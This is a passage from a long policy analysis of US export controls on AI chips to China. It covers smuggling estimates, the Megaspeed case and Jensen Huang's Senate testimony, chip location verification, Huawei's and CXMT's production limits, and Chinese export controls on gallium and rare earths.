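| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Allowed until April 2025, and again from July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4.8 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

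The H200 is older but not obsolete. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters ran mainly on chips of its generation, Hopper, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. The new policy was apparently meant to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. Tang and Tran (2026) argue in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that it failed to do so because China kept pushing to replace American chips, and that the H200s meanwhile helped Chinese companies train frontier models.

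Beijing again limited the sales. It approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August 2026. Each company could buy up to about 100,000 chips under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them.

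Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November. Far more may be in Hong Kong. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report of about 600,000 H200s in storage there. At roughly $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the sales Nvidia reported.

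Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI servers fell from about 95 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent in 2025, and China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell to 9 per cent in the company's 2026 financial year. These figures come from *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026), an article on a minor news site, and are best read as approximate.

### How restricted chips reach China

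American companies design most AI chips but have them made abroad, so American police seldom see them. The chips then pass from a server maker to a distributor, a reseller and finally a user. Each of these sales is an opportunity for smuggling, as Tavenner (2026) points out in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with the export-control researcher Jacob Feldgoise.

Typically, a little-known company in Southeast Asia orders far more servers than its business could need. It tells the seller it will use them locally, then passes them to brokers who send them to China. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal in China, so dealers there can advertise them openly.

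In *Covert Compute*, a study for the research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) traced 50 such shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. Kondi also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips as part of larger contracts, often from companies with no credentials in the field. These quantities are tiny, but Kondi counted only chips named explicitly in public documents.

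The timing suggests that smuggling grew because the ban had begun to work. Chinese companies could still buy the A800 and H800 until October 2023, and Gregory Allen, a researcher who testified to a House committee in 2025, found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before then. By early 2024, industry sources were telling him about large operations smuggling H100s. To deceive inspectors, some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and put them on other machines.

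### Estimating the total

Epoch AI made two estimates of the total computing power of chips smuggled into China, in H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same processing power). The first starts from the chips that left legitimate supply chains. Public allegations from 2024 and 2025 add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounted these for false or exaggerated claims and scaled them up for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of grey-market vendors in China by the amount each sells in a year, which gave about 700,000.

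The two totals roughly agree, as expected, since every smuggled chip has to leave a supply chain and be sold to a buyer. The combined estimate is 660,000 through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of all China's AI compute, and three times the processing power of all the H20s that China had bought legally by April 2025.

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. If investigators and journalists have found 80 per cent of it, 300,000 known chips imply 375,000 in total, before discounting for false allegations. If they have found 10 per cent, the total is 3 million. Epoch AI reasonably bases its central guess of 25 per cent on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total, so the estimate could also change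 a lot if either allegation proved wrong.

Two earlier estimates are compatible with Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst at ChinaTalk later extended that work to estimate about 450,000 H100-equivalents over two years. But Epoch AI borrowed parts of its grey-market model from the CNAS study, so the three estimates aren't independent.

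### The gap in the trade statistics

The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the figure higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 4 December 2026). The figure comes from the firm's own model of where each AI chip goes. It excludes chips like the H20 that Nvidia designed to fit the rules, according to *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026).

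An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. Newer chips do more computation with the same power, so the total in H100-equivalents could be higher. This estimate is towards the top of Epoch AI's range or slightly above it, but it also covers most of 2026.

Nanos and colleagues support the figure with public trade statistics. China records 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan records shipping to China. Part of this gap arises because Taiwan records the country to which it ships goods, while China records the country that made them. If a Taiwanese factory sends a $400,000 server to Malaysia and a dealer there sends it on to China, Taiwan records $400,000 of exports to Malaysia and China records $400,000 of imports from Taiwan. The gap is therefore evidence of an indirect route, which can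 be legal. The ratio also looks large partly because Taiwan's direct shipments are so small.

The customs code is another problem because it also covers ordinary servers, which companies can sell to China freely, so Nanos and colleagues look at average prices. Shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, even with any ordinary servers included. That is about the price of a server with eight top accelerators, and an ordinary server costs a small fraction of it. The average also jumped in 2026 and overtook the American average. The researchers value the 2026 trade at a minimum of about $11 billion.

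This is good evidence that many AI servers have been going from Southeast Asia to China. Restricted chips can't be told apart from licensed ones by price alone. But licensed H200s should have travelled through the United States, so the Malaysian and Indonesian figures probably include few of them.

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a separate Epoch AI analysis of older data, found a similar discrepancy. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference in recording rules could explain some of this gap too, if Malaysian-made servers went through Hong Kong. Taken together, though, the trade figures make it hard to believe that smuggling was minor.

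Prosecutors have established much less. By November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). The largest case concerns $2.5 billion of servers made by Supermicro, and one of the company's co-founders is among the accused. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth that reached China, although prosecutors appear to believe that most of the servers went there. In support of this, Grunewald notes that the Bangkok company that reportedly received the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity to run them, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

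### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia within two years of its founding. In October 2023, the United States extended its chip export ban to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide. Three weeks later, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new Singapore entity, and four days after that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud partner. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) takes this history from New York Times reporting.

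Megaspeed went on to import at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more. It installed servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was generally legal until a new American rule restricted it in November 2026. Investigators also suspect that some of the chips went to China, which would be a crime. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request. It found about 86,000 chips and couldn't find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

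The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company together. The Justice Department has since taken over the case. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police found no offence, but investigations continue.

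McGuire reports that other Nvidia customers kept supplying Megaspeed after it was put on the list, possibly including Aivres, the American affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. American rules don't stop companies from selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States, so Aivres can buy them without a licence.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He also testified, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), that he had first learned of the Megaspeed investigation in 2024, the year before his earlier statement.

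Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying to justify sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A person can know about an investigation without having evidence of a crime, and Huang maintains in his written testimony that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He also wrote that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them.

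Nvidia may still not have looked very hard, since it had commercial reasons not to. McGuire mainly objects that Huang would not tell senators how many chips went to Megaspeed. Without such figures, the government can't tell how much compute China gained.

### What location checks could detect

The Commerce Department cannot reliably track where a chip goes after its first export. American authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), but this works only for shipments they already suspect. The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make companies build security features into advanced chips before export. These could include regular location checks. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence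 of diversion, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains.

The leading method measures how long a signal takes to travel from a trusted server to the chip and back. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = (200,000 km/s × round-trip time) / 2

If a chip's reply reaches a server in 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres of that server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. A smuggler can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip seem further away. The chip also has to sign its replies with a secret key, or another machine could reply in its place. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that the method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and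 that companies could add it cheaply through software alone.

Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University compared signal timing with physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and other kinds of geolocation. They judged that only signal timing and physical inspections were secure and accurate enough to use. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing.

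Such checks would probably have helped in the Megaspeed case. Regulators could have seen which of the 136,000 chips were responding from Malaysia and asked about the rest. A copied serial number would not deceive them, because the chip itself has to respond to the signal. The checks wouldn't stop anyone from using a smuggled chip, though, and someone would still have to follow up on the alerts. The Commerce Department's enforcement arm is badly short of resources, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

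Location also doesn't reveal who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* notes that a chip in a Singapore server might be running an American company's cloud service or training a model for an intermediary with Chinese ties. The chips that Megaspeed rented to Alibaba would have passed every location check.

### Whether the ban held China back or helped its chipmakers

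Even with smuggling, China has had far less compute than the United States. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips provide about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and about a third of China's, which implies that China had about 9 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025. Smuggled servers have sold for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which also suggests scarcity, since few companies would pay that if they could get enough chips legally. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI judged that Huawei's planned 2025 output would be too small and too scattered among developers to train frontier models.

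Critics reply that the shortage is temporary but the damage to American influence will last. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a fast-growing grey market have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint. Huang has long argued that giving up the Chinese market is bad for the United States. As Nvidia's share of that market fell to 55 per cent, Chinese chipmakers' share rose to 41 per cent. Patel and colleagues argue that renting chips abroad leaves China slightly less motivated to use its own accelerators, and that Washington can cut off this access almost at once.

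The ban almost certainly slowed China down, although critics are right that banned chips still got in. It is harder to know how much the ban helped Chinese chipmakers. Beijing turned away H20s in 2025 and most of the H200s on offer in 2026, even though Chinese companies plainly wanted them, so it evidently meant to protect its chipmakers from Nvidia whatever Washington did. But the American ban gave them that protection earlier, from 2023, when their chips were weakest and Chinese buyers would have had the least reason to choose them.

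## Chip factories and memory: China's effort to make its own AI chips

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that designs the Ascend line of accelerators, is Nvidia's main rival in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, which together will have less than 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's output that year. Chinese factories can't print the most advanced processors, and they make very little high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is the tighter limit in 2026.

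### What China has to replace

An accelerator made without foreign supply needs Chinese processors, memory, packaging and software.

The processors come from SMIC. American rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020, and no other Chinese foundry can make such advanced chips in large numbers.

The memory has to come mainly from CXMT, the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary memory in computers. CXMT has 10 per cent of global DRAM revenue. HBM is a stack of DRAM chips, and CXMT knows how to make the chips but has little experience stacking them.

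Packaging is the easiest of the four for China. Companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and American export controls don't cover much of the equipment. A large accelerator is still harder to assemble than an ordinary chip, and a mistake at this stage wastes good processors and scarce memory.

The software gap will take longer to close. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. CANN may improve as more Chinese developers use it and report bugs.

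### Repeated exposures and yield

Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print its finest patterns with repeated DUV exposures, which take longer and spoil more chips. SMIC's best mass-production process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

The share of chips that work is called the yield. It depends heavily on the size of the die, the single piece of silicon that the factory cuts from the wafer. If defects land at random and any defect ruins a die, then

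yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI takes as an example a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres and assumes a yield of 70 per cent. That implies D = 0.0026, or one defect in every 384 square millimetres. A standard wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so the same defect rate gives these results for larger dies, ignoring the space lost at the wafer's edge:

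| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Usable dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone processor | 137 | 516 | 70% | 361 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 177 | 35% | 62 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 106 | 18% | 19 |
| Near the largest printable size | 800 | 88 | 12% | 11 |

SMIC's real yields may be quite different, but the effect of die size would be similar. Both Ascend models use two dies, so one wafer would give nine 910Cs or 31 of the newer 950s. A 950 has about two-thirds of a 910C's computing power, but a wafer of 950s would provide about twice as much in total as a wafer of 910Cs. This is probably why Huawei made the die smaller.

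If the extra exposures raise the defect rate by half, the yield of the 950 die falls from 35 to 21 per cent, and the wafer gives 37 usable dies instead of 62. Each usable die then costs two-thirds more, before the factory pays for the extra machine time.

### The chips TSMC made for Sophgo

Many of Huawei's processors did not come from SMIC. Analysts who took apart an Ascend 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

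The TSMC dies reached Huawei through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. In 2024, according to Epoch AI, Huawei used Sophgo to buy about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers, which TSMC could not legally sell to Huawei directly. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and alerted the American authorities after the dies turned up in Huawei's products.

In January 2025, the Commerce Department blacklisted Sophgo. It also told foundries to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer or packaging company could show otherwise. The affair exposed a weakness in the foreign direct product rule. Although the rule gave Washington authority over TSMC, TSMC knew only who had placed the order, not who the chips were for.

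Huawei's past output is a poor guide to what China can make alone. Huawei produced about 800,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025, but it used a stock of Taiwanese processors and Korean memory that it couldn't legally replace.

### Memory

The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024. Chinese companies had expected this and bought about 13 million stacks in the last months of that year. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips, before any losses in packaging. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

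CXMT isn't ready to fill the gap. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that the company planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, by the end of the year. Only 20 to 30 per cent of its output was usable, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. In tests, the memory performed more like the previous generation.

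A small drop in the success rate of each layer causes a large drop in the yield of finished stacks. If a stack of eight chips works only when every layer does, a yield of 70 per cent requires each layer to succeed about 96 per cent of the time. At 84 per cent per layer, only a quarter of the stacks work. The gap in skill between CXMT and SK Hynix may therefore be smaller than the gap in their yields, and CXMT could improve quickly. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gives 2027 as a possible date for mass production.

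A company that starts production even though it has to discard three-quarters of its output must have desperate customers. According to Reuters, Chinese chipmakers were paying several times the normal price for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) through unofficial channels, and Huawei and three Chinese rivals had raised their accelerator prices by 20 to 50 per cent.

Huawei's Ascend 950 is its first accelerator with memory that it designed itself, but the company has disclosed little about production, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). In late November, Downing (2026) still found, in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source and that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume.

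Epoch AI's explanation is that much of this memory isn't really HBM. The 950 comes in two versions, one for each stage of running a model. The model first processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of computation, and then generates its answer piece by piece, which requires fast memory. The 950PR, for the first stage, moves 1.6 terabytes a second and probably uses a slower kind of DRAM that CXMT can make in quantity. The 950DT, for the second, moves 4 terabytes a second and needs HBM.

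### Huawei's output and roadmap

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 production from the number of accelerators each source of memory could support. The last column is a rough calculation based on each chip's speed, and its total is slightly below Epoch AI's own figure of 880,000 H100-equivalents.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower DRAM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
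| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese firm | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Foreign memory therefore goes into about a third of the units, which provide more than two-fifths of the computing power. The smuggling figures are speculative, because Epoch AI inferred them from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. The estimate of 240,000 units with Chinese HBM also looks optimistic, because CXMT was preparing only limited HBM3E production in October. But even if Huawei made none of those units, its total would still be about 760,000 H100-equivalents.

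Nvidia's 2026 output is about 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia makes roughly four times as many chips as Huawei, and its chips are on average about seven times as powerful.

Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960 in 2027 and the 970 in 2028, each with twice the computing power of its predecessor. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei showed a faster version of this schedule at its annual conference in September 2026. SMIC's process will improve little over that period, so the extra computing power has to come from larger dies or more of them in each package. Larger dies lower the yield, and bigger packages are harder to assemble. Huawei also hopes to stack processor dies, but its first accelerator built this way isn't due until 2030.

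Nvidia's chips are improving too, and Epoch AI expects the best of them to be about 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's best in 2027. The Ascend 970, expected in late 2028, would be the first Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, a chip from late 2024.

Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its next system joins 8,192 accelerators, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. These counts aren't directly comparable, because all 72 Nvidia chips can exchange data at full speed at once, while distant chips in Huawei's system have to share connections. Building larger systems also doesn't relieve the shortage of chips.

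Epoch AI also modelled Huawei's output using only Chinese HBM. In the model, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output is nearly 200 times as large. By 2028, CXMT's expansion reduces Nvidia's lead in HBM to 11 times, but Nvidia's newer chips get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output is still about 100 times as large. Huawei would then be making about a million H100-equivalents a year. In a very optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, it would make 12 to 18 million in 2030, still less than a fifth of Nvidia's projected output for 2028.

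These projections depend on plans that Nvidia and CXMT may change, but they would have to be enormously wrong for Huawei to rival Nvidia in volume this decade. Huawei has already put off selling Ascend chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home, as Shilov reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026).

### Most of the sales but little of the training

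Chinese chips nevertheless dominate the Chinese market. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reports a TrendForce forecast that in 2026 domestic chip suppliers will have 56 per cent of the country's AI server market, chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves 23 per cent, and foreign suppliers 21 per cent. TrendForce put foreign suppliers' combined share in 2025 at 34 per cent, well below the 55 per cent that Mills gave for Nvidia alone, so analysts evidently measure this market differently.

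Shares of sales don't reflect differences in computing power between chips, which can be large. If the forecast counts chips, then out of every hundred sold, 56 Ascend 950s would have about as much computing power as 28 H100s, and 21 Nvidia H200s would have as much as 21 H100s. One year's sales also leave out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already own and those they rent abroad.

Training a frontier model keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, and immature software can ruin the run. Faults do less damage when a company runs a finished model, because it can divide the work among many smaller groups of chips. Beijing has reinforced the split between training and running models by telling Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. A developer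 can then train on Nvidia chips abroad and serve its customers at home with Huawei's Ascend chips.

DeepSeek, for example, still trains mostly on Nvidia chips but plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, The Straits Times reports. That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. In December, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

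The division may not last. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If Meituan's claim is true, Chinese chips can already train very large models, though doing so probably costs more than with Nvidia's chips.

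### Where China's computing power comes from

Before the United States tightened its rules in November 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP) had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute by renting from overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). That leaves about 60 per cent for chips that Chinese companies make themselves or import legally.

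ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote use of foreign compute at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If the 2.8 million is the same third of China's compute, China would have nearly 9 million H100-equivalents in all by then. About 600,000 would be smuggled, close to Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025, and more than 5 million would be domestic or legally imported.

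The forecast of five million looks high. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80 per cent of the computing power of Chinese-made AI chips, which implies about 1.1 million H100-equivalents from all Chinese designers in 2026. Only about 40,000 H200s had entered the mainland by November. China could reach the forecast if the H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong crossed the border and its own output grew quickly. Otherwise, the total would be smaller and rented chips would make up more of it, so the new American limits on remote access could hurt Chinese developers even more.

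One large site gives some idea of the difference in scale. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power each building could use, and looked for signs such as turning fans to tell which buildings were running. They assumed that Huawei had filled the buildings with the chips it was selling about four months earlier.

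This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger therefore has roughly 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Nobody outside Huawei has counted the chips, and the estimate's 90 per cent range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

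China's plentiful electricity lets Huawei run less power-efficient chips, but Huawei still has to obtain enough of them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power capacity of the working buildings at Huawei's Horinger campus at 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.4 for an actual H100, including its cooling. Epoch AI projects that the campus will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

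### Whether the controls sped up Chinese self-supply

Critics of the controls think the policy created the competitor it was supposed to hold back. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry, points to Huawei's new position at the centre of China's AI effort, years after Donald Trump tried to cripple the company in his first term. The controls could plausibly have helped Huawei, because Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips have to buy Huawei's Ascend chips, which gives the company revenue and helps it find faults in its software.

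Others think China would have done much the same without the controls. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that China had been developing its own chips for years before the AI boom. Supporters of the controls add that the effort remains too small to matter much. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That is too strong if it refers to Huawei's total output, since a hundred times its 2026 output would be almost four times Nvidia's, but it is about right for the Ascend chips that contain Chinese HBM.

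The two sides are partly talking about different things, self-sufficiency and total compute. The controls probably did increase the Chinese share of the chips China buys. But they also cut Huawei off from TSMC, Korean memory and EUV machines. Huawei would surely have made more and better accelerators with them, so China has less compute than it would otherwise have had.

There is still dispute over how much self-sufficiency Beijing would have forced on its companies without US export controls. Its refusal of H20s and H200s suggests it would have forced a great deal, although by then the controls had given it years of reasons to distrust American supply. CXMT's history is just as ambiguous. It began work on HBM3E as early as 2024, possibly before Washington restricted HBM, but Chinese companies were already hoarding memory that year because they expected a ban.

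Order records from Chinese cloud companies would help show why they switched to Ascends. If they switched only after October 2023, when it became illegal to sell them the A800 and H800, the ban was probably the cause. If they were already switching while those chips were freely available, pressure from Beijing or fear of a future ban must have mattered more.

Chipmaking tools offer a cleaner comparison, because the United States controls some and not others. Chinese factories can still buy foreign machines that bond one die to another. China's share of sales at the leading maker, Besi of the Netherlands, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. Even so, the Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced a competing machine in March 2026. If Chinese toolmakers win customers as quickly for bonding machines as for the kinds of equipment that the United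 States restricts, the controls account for little of China's progress.

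## Minerals: China's export controls on gallium and rare earths

Chinese AI developers depend on foreign processors and memory, but the companies that make them depend on China for several metals. Since 2023, China has restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths, usually soon after the United States imposed new tariffs or technology controls. These restrictions won concessions from the United States in 2025 but did not prevent a new American chip rule in November 2026.

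### What the metals do

The processor in an AI accelerator is mostly silicon, and gallium matters more in the equipment around the processor. Gallium arsenide turns electricity into light efficiently, so manufacturers use it in lasers that send data over optical fibre. Gallium nitride chips switch high voltages with little loss, which makes them useful in power supplies. Germanium goes into the glass core of optical fibre, and chipmakers also mix it with silicon in some fast transistors.

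The rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry. Neodymium is used to make strong magnets, and small amounts of dysprosium and terbium keep those magnets working when they get hot. Data centres use these magnets in hard disks and cooling fans, and chip-equipment makers use them in the motors that position wafers. Equipment makers also coat the inside of etching machines with yttrium compounds, which resist corrosion.

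AI accounts for only part of the demand for these metals. Carmakers and arms manufacturers also need them, and shortages in those industries caused much of the political pressure on Washington in 2025.

### Why refining is more concentrated than mining

China has 52 per cent of the world's rare-earth reserves, mines 69 per cent of the ore and does 90 per cent of the processing, according to Akimitsu. It has about 1 per cent of cobalt reserves but refines 79 per cent of the metal.

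Rare earths are hard to separate because they are chemically similar, and the process is polluting. Geology doesn't explain China's lead in this work, which Eunews (2026), summarising research for the EU Institute for Security Studies, credits to state subsidies, cheap energy and looser environmental rules. Chinese refiners also have decades of experience, and in 2023 China banned exports of rare-earth processing technology.

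Gallium is the clearest case of a chokepoint created by people rather than by geological scarcity. It has no ore of its own, but occurs in tiny amounts in bauxite, the ore of aluminium. The world's bauxite contains more than a million tonnes of gallium, and refiners produce only about 900 tonnes a year, 99 per cent of it in China. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped production between 2013 and 2016, when cheaper Chinese gallium was available. These figures come from *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary.

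A Western company could produce gallium again without opening a new mine. Western refineries already process about a third of the world's alumina, the intermediate product between bauxite and aluminium, and could add equipment to recover the gallium dissolved in it. Akimitsu cites a 2016 estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times as much gallium as was then produced, though the multiple is probably smaller now.

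Competition is the harder problem. Chinese plants can make 1,600 tonnes of gallium a year, about 700 tonnes more than they now produce. That spare capacity is more than 35 times annual US consumption, so Chinese producers could easily undercut a newcomer.

### A higher price and a complete cut-off

The cost-share formula multiplies the percentage change in an input's price by θ, the input's share of a product's cost, to give the percentage change in that product's cost.

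Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and contains $10 worth of some metal, so the metal's share of the cost, θ, is 0.1%. If the metal's price triples, a rise of 200%, the chip's cost rises by 0.1% × 200% = 0.2%, or $20. If the supply stops, the manufacturer can't make the chip.

The formula describes small changes around the current price. After a large increase, manufacturers look for ways to use less of the metal, so the original θ no longer applies. The 0.2 per cent figure is exact only if they can't use any less, and is otherwise too high. The US Department of Energy estimates that doubling the price would cut the heavy rare-earth content of certain magnets by about 43 per cent. The formula also assumes that a manufacturer can buy as much as it needs at the new price, which it can't do if supply is cut off.

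How much a rise in rare-earth prices affects a company also depends heavily on its place in the supply chain. In its *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) puts rare earths at about 40 per cent of the cost of a magnet but less than 1 per cent of the value of a car. If rare-earth prices tripled, magnets would cost about 80 per cent more to make, but a car would cost only 0.1 per cent more.

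Losing gallium would do far more damage than the amount spent on it suggests, but it would not cripple the American economy. The United States imported only about $15 million of gallium metal in 2025, plus $120 million of gallium arsenide wafers. A complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium could reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01 per cent, according to a USGS study cited in *China germanium and gallium ban could lead to $3.4B hole*.

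Rare earths are a much stronger threat. The IEA estimates that China's broadest controls, fully applied, would put $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China at risk. That figure is the value of the goods that depend on the metals, not a forecast of losses.

### From licences to a truce

Since August 2023, Chinese exporters have needed a licence to sell gallium or germanium abroad. Each shipment needed a committed end user, which made it hard for foreign buyers to rebuild their stocks, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2025). Even inside China, the price of gallium rose from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024.

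In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for new American chip controls. Schnebele estimates that American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, to 25 tonnes, even though the ban was in force until November. Most of the metal presumably came through third countries, as it had before the ban, but American buyers paid about 30 per cent more per kilogram than in 2024.

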